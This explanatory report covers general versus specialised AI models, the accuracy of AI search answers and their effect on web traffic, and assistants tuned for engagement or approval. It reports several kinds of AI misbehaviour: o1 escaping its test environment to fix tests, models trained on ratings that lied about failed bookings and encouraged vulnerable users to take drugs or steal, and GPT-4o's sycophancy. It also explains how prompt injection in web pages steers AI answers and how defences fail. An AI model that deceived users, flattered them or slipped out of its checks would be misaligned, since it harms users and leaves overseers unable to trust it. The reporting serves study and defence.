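People who expect general models to absorb specialised systems usually start from *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of moves, while most researchers had been trying to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

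Sutton argues that researchers work as though computation were fixed, which makes adding their own knowledge look like the only way to improve a system. This helps at first, but if the price of computation halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. Learning and look-ahead search can use all the extra computation, while hand-written rules gain little from it and can make a system harder to expand.

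Sutton's essay argues for general methods, but it doesn't imply that one set of weights will do every job. AlphaZero fits the lesson, yet it used a separate network for each game. The argument extends to general models absorbing specialised systems only if the boundaries between systems also count as human knowledge. Engineers decided that a feed should retrieve items first and rank them afterwards, and that a chatbot should send a search engine a typed query. If learned arrangements usually beat designed ones, those boundaries should eventually disappear too, as some did when Kuaishou replaced its cascade with OneRec.

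However, calling a search engine or a chess program is also a way to use more computation. A model that learns when to call them is as consistent with Sutton's advice as one that does everything itself.

### Tools and agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen makes a different argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In this debate, a "tool" is an AI that works out an answer and leaves a person to act on it, while an "agent" acts on the answer itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in the early 2010s that advanced AI could remain a tool, which he thought would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. His main example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He also mentioned Google Search and the chess program Rybka.

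Branwen expects agents to win partly because people slow tools down. If a person's checks take half the time for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs to help choose moves. The humans were useful at first, but from about 2007 their mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

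Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what data to collect, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing. In principle, the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to answer. Branwen adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow adoption of agents.

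Commercial demand seems to support the prediction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. But much of the ability of today's agents comes from pre-training, when a model takes no actions.

Even if Branwen is right, agents might use specialised systems without absorbing them. Branwen's list of things an agent can learn to use includes external software, large databases and the internet. Search-R1, for example, learned to search Wikipedia, which stayed outside its weights.

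### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case for a division of labour. In Drexler's model, "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems can have general intelligence even if no single system in it does.

The argument begins with the claim that people value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every skill. People will keep wanting new services, but developing them can itself be an AI service. The collection of services can then expand to cover any task, so there is little practical reason to combine all its abilities in one agent that pursues its own goals.

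Bounded services can still have broad knowledge. A translation system only turns one text into another, but it may need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology to do so. Drexler also expects outside resources to limit what a system learns. If a model can call Stockfish throughout its training, and its developers reward it for using little computation, it gains nothing by learning to evaluate chess positions itself.

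Drexler's report came out just before language models showed how much one network could do. The same model can now translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. Drexler had argued that combining general abilities in one agent would add complexity for little benefit, and that argument now looks much weaker. The claim that bounded tasks are easier to test doesn't depend on that argument.

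### Two views from Google DeepMind

Both views have current defenders at Google. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, expects models to absorb the software, or harness, that developers build around them. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind’s Logan Kilpatrick*, an interview recorded after Google's annual conference in May 2026, he predicted that within 12 months developers would probably gain little advantage from building their own harness. He also described Omni, a single model meant to do the work of about eight, including separate models for text, music, images and video. Google released it first for video editing because its other functions were not yet good enough.

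Kilpatrick said that "model" used to mean a set of weights but now covers a whole system, including web search and the ability to run code. A search engine can therefore become part of "the model" in his sense while its index stays separate from the weights. To a customer, the search engine seems to have been absorbed, but technically it is still a tool that the model calls on.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects general models such as Gemini and Claude to use specialised systems as tools. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said he didn't expect "one giant brain", because putting all the protein data into Gemini would damage its language skills. Before Gemini's release, The Decoder reported his similar idea of a central model that directs each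 request to the right specialised tool.

Experiments with Spotify's NEO showed that such damage can happen but that freezing the original weights can prevent it, at least at first, so this is partly an engineering problem. The extra computation may be a more lasting reason to keep the systems separate, because a general model that could predict protein shapes would still have to run a large network for a job that a smaller one can do.

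### Indexes, rankers and game engines

None of these writers made a detailed forecast for all three kinds of system, but their arguments have different implications:

| System | If general models absorb it | If general models call on it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The model finds information without a separate index | The index remains, and models send it queries |
| Feed ranker | A general model orders the feed itself | Small rankers remain, with help from general models |
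| Game engine | A general model plays as well without outside help | The model passes the position to an engine |

General models have taken over much of the work around the search index, but the index itself has so far remained separate because a model's fixed weights go out of date. AI Mode depends on a search index, and Google's developer guide, *Using tools with Gemini API*, lists Google Search among the tools that Gemini models can call. Kilpatrick accepts that some developers will want a different search provider even when a model comes with its own. Even Kuaishou's UniSearch, which generates its results directly, needs a separate record of which IDs are valid.

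The evidence from recommendation feeds is mixed. Meta's HSTU recommendation model kept improving with more computation, which supports Sutton's claim that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run. But general models are still too expensive to rank posts every time someone opens a feed.

A follower of Sutton could answer that computation will get cheaper. In the earlier example, a language model needed 40,000 times as much computation as a small ranker. If prices halved every two years, the language model would take about 30 years to become as cheap to run as the small ranker is today, and by then the small ranker would be cheaper too. Better model design could close the gap much sooner. Hassabis says that distillation brings the abilities of Google's leading models to its very small ones within six months to a year. But a small ranker distilled from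 a general model would still be a specialised system.

In games, specialised programs still lead wherever someone has compared them fairly with general models, and researchers continue to build new ones, such as Ataraxos for Stratego. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, said in April that all the leading general models were "pretty poor at games". When he played chess against Gemini, it sometimes recognised that a move was a blunder but played it anyway because it couldn't find a better one. General models have improved since then. If one of them matched Stockfish without using tools, that would be strong evidence that general models will absorb specialised systems, though a company might still prefer Stockfish because it costs almost nothing to run.

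### General models that build specialised systems

The two views are compatible when a general model writes, trains or directs a specialised system. Researchers used ChatGPT's rankings to train a small reranker for search results, and Gemini translated the problems that AlphaProof practised on. General models also write ordinary software. Kilpatrick said that people had used AI Studio to build about 350,000 Android apps in roughly a week. In each case, a general model does part of what Drexler calls the service of developing new services. The general model gets its abilities from large-scale learning, as Sutton would expect, while bounded systems do the routine work.

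This way of building services has an economic consequence that Drexler's report didn't discuss. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 forum post, training every service from scratch makes little sense when a company can train one foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt. Suppose 1,000 services would cost $50 million each to train separately, or $50 billion in total. If a foundation model costs $2 billion and adapting it costs $1 million per service, the total falls to $3 billion. But only a company that can raise the initial $2 billion can train the foundation model, so a few firms end up supplying the models behind many services.

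The economist Robin Hanson had drawn a related distinction in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Drexler's argument was about how finely tasks divide, while Hanson's earlier work was about the size of individual innovations. Work can divide into thousands of small services that all depend on one large investment. This fits Hassabis's account of Google's position, in which he said nobody has enough spare computing power to build two different frontier models at full size.

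One reader of the 2023 post thought it conceded too much to Drexler, arguing that AI was already moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit, and gave GPT-4 as an example. That description may fit how people use a chatbot better than how it works, since the same chat window can have a search engine, a code runner and several models behind it.

### What the choice changes for safety

Separate systems make some errors easier to find. If an assistant recommends a losing chess move, its developer can check the records to see whether Stockfish suggested the move or the language model misreported it. Drexler argues that this works even when nobody understands how either component works internally, because engineers can still control and monitor what passes between them. For example, a system that plans food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it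 called one for making nerve poisons, that alone would justify an alarm.

But a record of every message may not reveal a fault that arises from how the components interact. Drexler warns that linked services could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. A single model can also be partly inspected. Hassabis found Gemini's chess blunder by reading its written reasoning, although such reasoning may leave out some of what led to the move.

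A separate component is also easier to replace or switch off. Google could disconnect its search index from AI Mode without retraining the model, whereas removing a skill built into a model could damage other skills that use the same weights.

Switching off a component removes an ability only if the model has no other way to get it. A model that loses access to Stockfish but can still write and run code might build a simpler chess program. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions a case in which OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Modular design therefore needs restrictions that the model can't get around. It also needs a company willing to switch the component off, which is harder to do once many products depend on it.

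When many products share a model, they can share its faults. Suppose two systems check an assistant's answers and each misses 10% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the errors will get past both. If both systems come from the same foundation model and have the same blind spots, they could miss the same 10%, and the second check would add nothing. Drexler considers diversity essential to such checks, but services that look separate may derive from the same model. Hassabis says Google has more than a dozen products with at least a billion users each, all of which use Gemini or related technology in some way. Kilpatrick said Google is also building agent features in Search, the Gemini app and other products on a shared harness.

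When products share a model, the company can correct a fault once and send the correction to every product. With hundreds of unrelated systems, it would have to find and fix the fault in each. But a correction to the shared model could cause a new fault in every product at once, so the company would still need to test each one.

Concentration gives a few companies control over who can use the most capable models. This could improve safety, as the 2023 post acknowledges, because governments would have fewer developers to supervise and a developer could withdraw a dangerous model from everyone at once. The same control would let a developer cut off a competitor or change its terms for thousands of businesses that have no good alternative. Modular design doesn't prevent this if every module depends on the same supplier.

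Developers lose much of that control when they publish a model's weights. Hassabis said that Google's open Gemma 4 models were downloaded about 40 million times in two and a half weeks. Google can't recall those copies. It publishes its smallest models partly because it wants to run them on phones, glasses and robots, where outsiders could probably extract the weights anyway. Google can still refuse access to its search index, which stays on its own servers, and any copy would soon be out of date.

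## What changes when people get answers instead of links?

The web has always contained false claims. With a ranked list of links, the reader can see who published a claim before deciding whether to believe it. An AI Overview or a chatbot's reply combines claims from several pages into one answer, so the reader has to trust both the pages and the model's summary of them.

### How often the answers are wrong

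Studies often measure only whether an answer is true or only whether its cited pages support it. An answer can meet one standard without the other, because a true statement can cite a page that doesn't support it and an accurate summary can repeat a page's mistake.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, measured support. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending American searches and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. A language model split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages:

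| What the cited pages do | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly support the claim | 84.6% |
| Support a vaguer version of it | 4.4% |
| Conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Contradict the claim | 2.7% |
| Do not mention it | 7.0% |

About 11% of the claims therefore lacked proper support, or 1.4 claims in an average Overview. Two human annotators checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The 7% figure is probably a little too high, because the software skipped social media and video sites, which may contain some of the missing support. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram supplied almost 13% of the citations. Half the searches were about sport, so the sample doesn't reflect how most people use Google.

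The same study compared the Overviews' sources with the ordinary results beside them. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, where Reuters scores 1 and Facebook 0.41, the cited sites averaged 0.73 and the first-page results 0.61. But only about half of all the links had a score, and an earlier study that sorted sites into broad categories had found the opposite. Xu and colleagues also found that the summaries' faithfulness was largely independent of their sources' credibility.

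Oumi, a company that sells tools for checking AI output, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3 (The Decoder, *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*). But only 39% of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported by their citations (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). On 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, the newer model gave more correct answers (94% against 89%) but fewer that were both correct and fully supported (38% against 52%).

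Google said the test had "serious holes". SimpleQA contains some wrong answers, and it doesn't resemble what people search for, because OpenAI built it from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. That addresses the complaint about wrong answers, but not the one about unrepresentative questions. Oumi also checked claims only against the cited passages, whereas Xu and colleagues used whole pages, which may help explain why Oumi found support for just 67% of claims.

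An AI answer can introduce an error even when the search finds the right source, as one of the mistakes shows. Asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the right website, which lists him as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. A list of links would have led the reader to the right page. But as The Decoder points out, the test didn't include a comparison with ordinary search results, so it can't show whether people would have got more than 91% right by reading the pages themselves.

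Results for news look worse. In the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, defined in the BBC/EBU toolkit as something that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, and the models tested are now more than a year old. The 45% is also a broader measure than Oumi's 9% of wrong answers, since it includes accurate answers with misleading attributions.

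A test from 2026 suggests that newer chatbots still struggle with facts that change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five of them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July. They were usually right and avoided repeating well-known myths, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. But in mid-September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, two months after Andy Burnham had replaced him. Gemini calculated how many migrants had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of the year by subtracting July's arrivals from a running total that included 1 August, so its answer wrongly included that day. Several chatbots gave different answers on different days when asked when England last won a major football trophy. Full Fact's main concern was that the chatbots gave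 right and wrong answers in the same confident tone.

### Fewer visits to the pages behind the answers

The best-known figures on traffic come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which analyzed 68,879 different Google searches made by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

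This comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google doesn't show them at random. They appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word and only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types "how many ounces in a pound" may never have intended to visit a website, while someone who types "facebook" almost certainly did. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so it didn't always know what the person had seen.

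Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Pew's data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. People were still less likely to click when a summary appeared. For a short keyword search, the researchers estimated that the odds of a click with a summary were roughly half the odds without one. However, two queries of the same length and form can still need very different answers, and the researchers say that their data cannot establish cause.

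An experiment can measure the effect of AI summaries by randomly assigning who sees them. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid American Chrome users to install an extension for two weeks. For 374 randomly chosen people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. In each group, more than 95% said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

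| | With AI Overview | AI Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

These figures cover only the searches for which Google produced an Overview. On the other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), so it is unlikely that they just had different habits. The Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38%, or 39.8% in a later version of the analysis. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page.

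Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. Averaged over all searches, clicks fall by about 16%, from 0.62 per search without Overviews (0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63) to 0.53 with them (0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63). The participants were desktop users who take online surveys, so the figure could differ for phone users or the general public.

Wikipedia offers evidence on a much larger scale. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the fact that Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but kept them out of default search results in Germany and France until 2025. They compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles. The average English article went from 4,222 search visits a month before the launch to 3,559 after it, keeping 84.3% of its traffic. The average German one went from 624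 to 557, keeping 89.2%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so English articles lost about 5.5% relative to German ones. The French comparison gives 4.8%. (Many articles still quote about 15%, from an earlier version of the study.)

The loss is much smaller than in the experiment, partly because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States and Google showed fewer Overviews in 2024. The method assumes that nothing else affected only English traffic during those months. If Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did, ChatGPT caused some of the 5.5% loss.

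Individual publishers report far larger losses, but these are harder to interpret. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but two of those three years came before AI Overviews. Across publishers, Google search traffic fell by a third in 2025, according to a figure quoted in Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*. Visits from chatbots are growing fast but don't come close to replacing the lost search traffic.

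Google says AI Overviews help websites by making search more useful, so people search more and follow better links. It has also said that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested both claims. People with Overviews searched no more than people without them, stayed no longer on the pages they visited, and were no less likely to leave immediately. By April 2026, Google had published no traffic data of its own to compare with such studies.

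Some sites may gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after the Overviews arrived. Reddit rarely tops the ordinary results, but the Overviews cite it often, so it had less traffic to lose and more to gain than Wikipedia. A wider move to AI Mode would probably hurt most sites more than the Overviews do. In Similarweb panel data reported by Search Engine Journal, people went on to another website after 1.6% to 2.5% of AI Mode queries, compared with 17% to 19% of traditional searches.

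### When the sources lose their income

An answer about killing weeds depends on somebody having tested herbicides and written up the results. Many sites that publish this kind of work rely on advertising for income, which they earn only when people visit. Xu and colleagues found display advertisements on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited.

Suppose a gardening site gets 100,000 visits a month from Google, earns $20 per thousand visits and costs $1,800 a month to run, leaving a profit of $200. If Google sends 16% fewer visits, income falls from $2,000 to $1,680 and the site loses $120 a month. The owner may stop updating it or close it. Google's answers don't get worse straight away, since it can still summarise the old pages, but after a few years they will describe products that shops no longer sell. The travel blog The Planet D has already closed, after losing 90% of its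 traffic.

Britain's competition regulator is giving publishers a right to opt out of AI Overviews, but a site that opts out still loses visits if Google writes the answer from a competitor's page. Paying publishers per citation would help with income but wouldn't replace the subscribers and regular readers they gain from visits. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to get better terms than small ones. They also suggest making source links much more prominent. Links inside AI Overviews have supplied only about 8% of all clicks in their data.

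These traffic studies don't show whether the supply of good pages has begun to shrink, but AI is changing what the web contains. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, one in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. If such pages replace original reporting and testing, models will increasingly summarise other models' summaries, and an error could spread to several pages that look like independent sources.

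### Writing pages for the model

People have manipulated search rankings since search engines began, by stuffing pages with popular words or buying links. If this works, the page moves up the list, but the reader still sees it under its own name beside other results and has to click before its text can have much effect.

When a model writes the answer, its input combines text from web pages with the question and the developer's instructions. A page's author can therefore influence the answer in two ways. The author can make claims that the model is likely to repeat. For example, a herbicide maker could publish a guide to the ten best herbicides that ranks its own product first, and the model might describe that product as the most recommended without mentioning who recommended it. The author can also address the model directly, perhaps in text that human visitors can't see, and tell it to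 ignore competing products. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions to follow from text to summarise.

In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) tested how rewriting a web page changes its share of an AI-generated answer. They had a language model answer questions from five pages at a time and calculated how much of each answer came from the rewritten page. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised a page's share by up to about 40%. Repeating keywords, an older way to raise search rankings, didn't help. Pages that ranked low in the search results gained most. The study measured prominence, not accuracy, so an invented statistic might work as well as a real one. Its model was also much weaker than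 today's, and the gains would largely cancel out if every site copied the method.

Steering Google's AI Overviews doesn't always take much skill. People can do it with self-published blog posts, and a BBC podcast host has done so, according to *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

One defence is to use several reputable sources. The typical AI Overview in the study by Xu and colleagues cited eight, so a single dishonest page would usually appear alongside others, though there may be no others on an obscure subject.

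Developers can also mark text from web pages as material to read, not obey. Hines and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft reported that this method, which they call spotlighting, cut the success rate of prompt injection from over 50% to below 2% in tests, but those attacks were not designed to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Such defences don't help with the herbicide maker's guide, because the model is supposed to use what the page claims and has to judge whether it is true.

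### What readers lose and gain

A results page lets people compare sources even if they open only one, because they can see who else has written on the subject. An AI answer can hide how narrow its sources are. Press Gazette reports that when Searchable, a company that sells advice on appearing in AI answers, asked five AI services about 100 British towns and cities, police websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers to questions about crime. Police forces are a good source for crime figures, but not for whether they handled a case well. The links may show that an answer relies on the police, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

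Citations can also reassure people who never open them. In a randomised experiment by Li and Aral (2025), Americans trusted AI search less than traditional search on average, but adding references raised their trust even when the references were wrong or invented. Xu and colleagues cite another controlled experiment using mock search pages, in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies. The summaries didn't necessarily mislead anyone, since accurate information can change minds too.

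In return, the reader gets a synthesis, which should save effort. Someone with a weedy lawn no longer has to combine three guides, and can ask follow-up questions without starting again. But Agarwal and Sen's participants found searching just as easy and satisfying without AI Overviews, perhaps because two weeks of ordinary searches included too few hard questions for the benefit to show.

The effort of searching through links may also help people learn. Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, in which people researched a topic through either a language model or web links and then wrote advice about it. Those who used the model felt they had learned less deeply. Their advice was shorter and less original, and other people were less likely to take it, even when both groups had seen the same core facts. This hardly matters when someone wants a quick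 fact. For a medical or financial decision, a reader can ask the model which sources disagree and why, then open them, though this uses up some of the time the answer saved.

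## What happens when an assistant is tuned for attention, sales or approval?

Readers can use links to check an answer's facts, but not to find out what the developer trained the model to achieve. That goal could be to keep people talking, sell them things or win their approval. Recommendation feeds similarly favour posts predicted to hold people's attention, because platforms earn money while people scroll.

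An assistant would have more ways than a feed to hold attention, make sales or win approval. A feed chooses among existing posts, while an assistant writes its own messages, can try another approach if the user hesitates, and may remember what the user said weeks ago.

Suppose someone furious with their manager asks an assistant whether to resign by email tonight. The developer scores each possible reply by taking how useful the user would judge it a month later, from 0 to 1, and adding a weight times the chance that the user keeps chatting.

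| Reply | Usefulness a month later | Chance of more chatting | Score with a weight of 0.5 | Score with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the morning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Do it, you deserve better | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

The assistant gives the cautious reply at a weight of 0.5 but encourages the user at any weight above about 0.83, even though its forecasts haven't changed. X's staff make a similar choice when they set the weights in the site's scoring formula.

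A real developer has a harder problem because it can record whether the user kept chatting but seldom learns what the user thought a month later. Reinforcement learning could also lead the model to replies that score higher than either of these.

### What engagement ranking does in feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

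The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings usually vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

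The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (+0.24), and readers felt worse about that side after reading them (by 0.17). Readers also felt slightly happier, so the algorithm favoured emotional tweets in general, and angry ones most of all.

In Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological timeline. Yet the audit's participants liked the algorithm's political tweets less, so time spent on a site is a poor guide to whether people value its political content. The audit measured immediate reactions to single tweets, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole.

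Lasting effects on attitudes are harder to find. In experiments with Meta, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, a feed without reshared posts, or a feed with fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected political polarisation, according to the summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

An experiment on X suggests one reason. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on current issues. They were, for example, 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Moving people from the algorithmic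 feed to the chronological one had little effect.

X's algorithm had led people to follow more conservative activists, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, Nature Asia. They kept following those accounts after the researchers switched the algorithm off, the University of St.Gallen explains. Experiments that switch off an algorithm, as Meta's chronological-feed experiment did, may therefore miss effects it has already had. But even on X, the researchers found no change in which party people identified with, and X has since replaced the algorithm they tested.

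Stray and colleagues tried to improve the ranking of feeds instead of switching it off. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, 9,386 people used their browser extension on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each person kept the normal ranking or got one of five alternatives, which used language models to find, for example, posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

On average, the five alternatives reduced the researchers' measure of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. When people rated their own party and the other party from 0 to 100, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points, which is roughly how much it grows in two and a half years at the long-term American rate. The estimated effect was a reduction for all five, but only two were statistically significant on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, and the other added news from reliable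 sources.

Stray and colleagues tested an extension that changed people's social media feeds. People using it spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so most people's phones still showed the usual feeds, which probably reduced the effects.

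Engagement ranking clearly changes what people see and how they feel as they read. Its measured effects on political attitudes are small or absent, except for a shift in X users' views on current issues.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a widely used assistant involved tuning for approval. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

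OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

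OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial that measured approval, because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the signal caused. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first post on the episode, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

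### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown that such training could go badly wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, over several rounds of conversations, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one test, the model tried to book a flight with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the trip. In another test, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model's answers were almost entirely harmless at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the users to do these things.

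Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of vulnerable users to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why training can produce this. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and they approve of good advice 20% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Other users approve of good advice 90% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time. A model that gives everyone good advice gets an approval rate of 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 88.6%. One that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets 11.6%. One that gives harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users gets 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 90% = 90%. Moving from the first model to the third would raise approval by 1.4 points, which the developer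 might take for a small improvement.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour didn't fall much, though the model scored better on the standard tests.

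Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better. In the booking test, this filtering could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

The experiments show what can happen when a model is trained on ratings that reward bad behaviour, but not how often real people give such ratings. Language models played the users and were instructed how to react. The largest model tested had 27 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading assistants have. The GPT-4o episode involved real users and a much larger product, but nobody has shown that the updated model singled out vulnerable people.

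### How persuasive an assistant can be

An assistant tuned for sales or influence would need to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human experts in four experiments with 6,923 members of the public. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

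The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the humans did. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than AI. After eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed the debaters what AI would have said in their place, they improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

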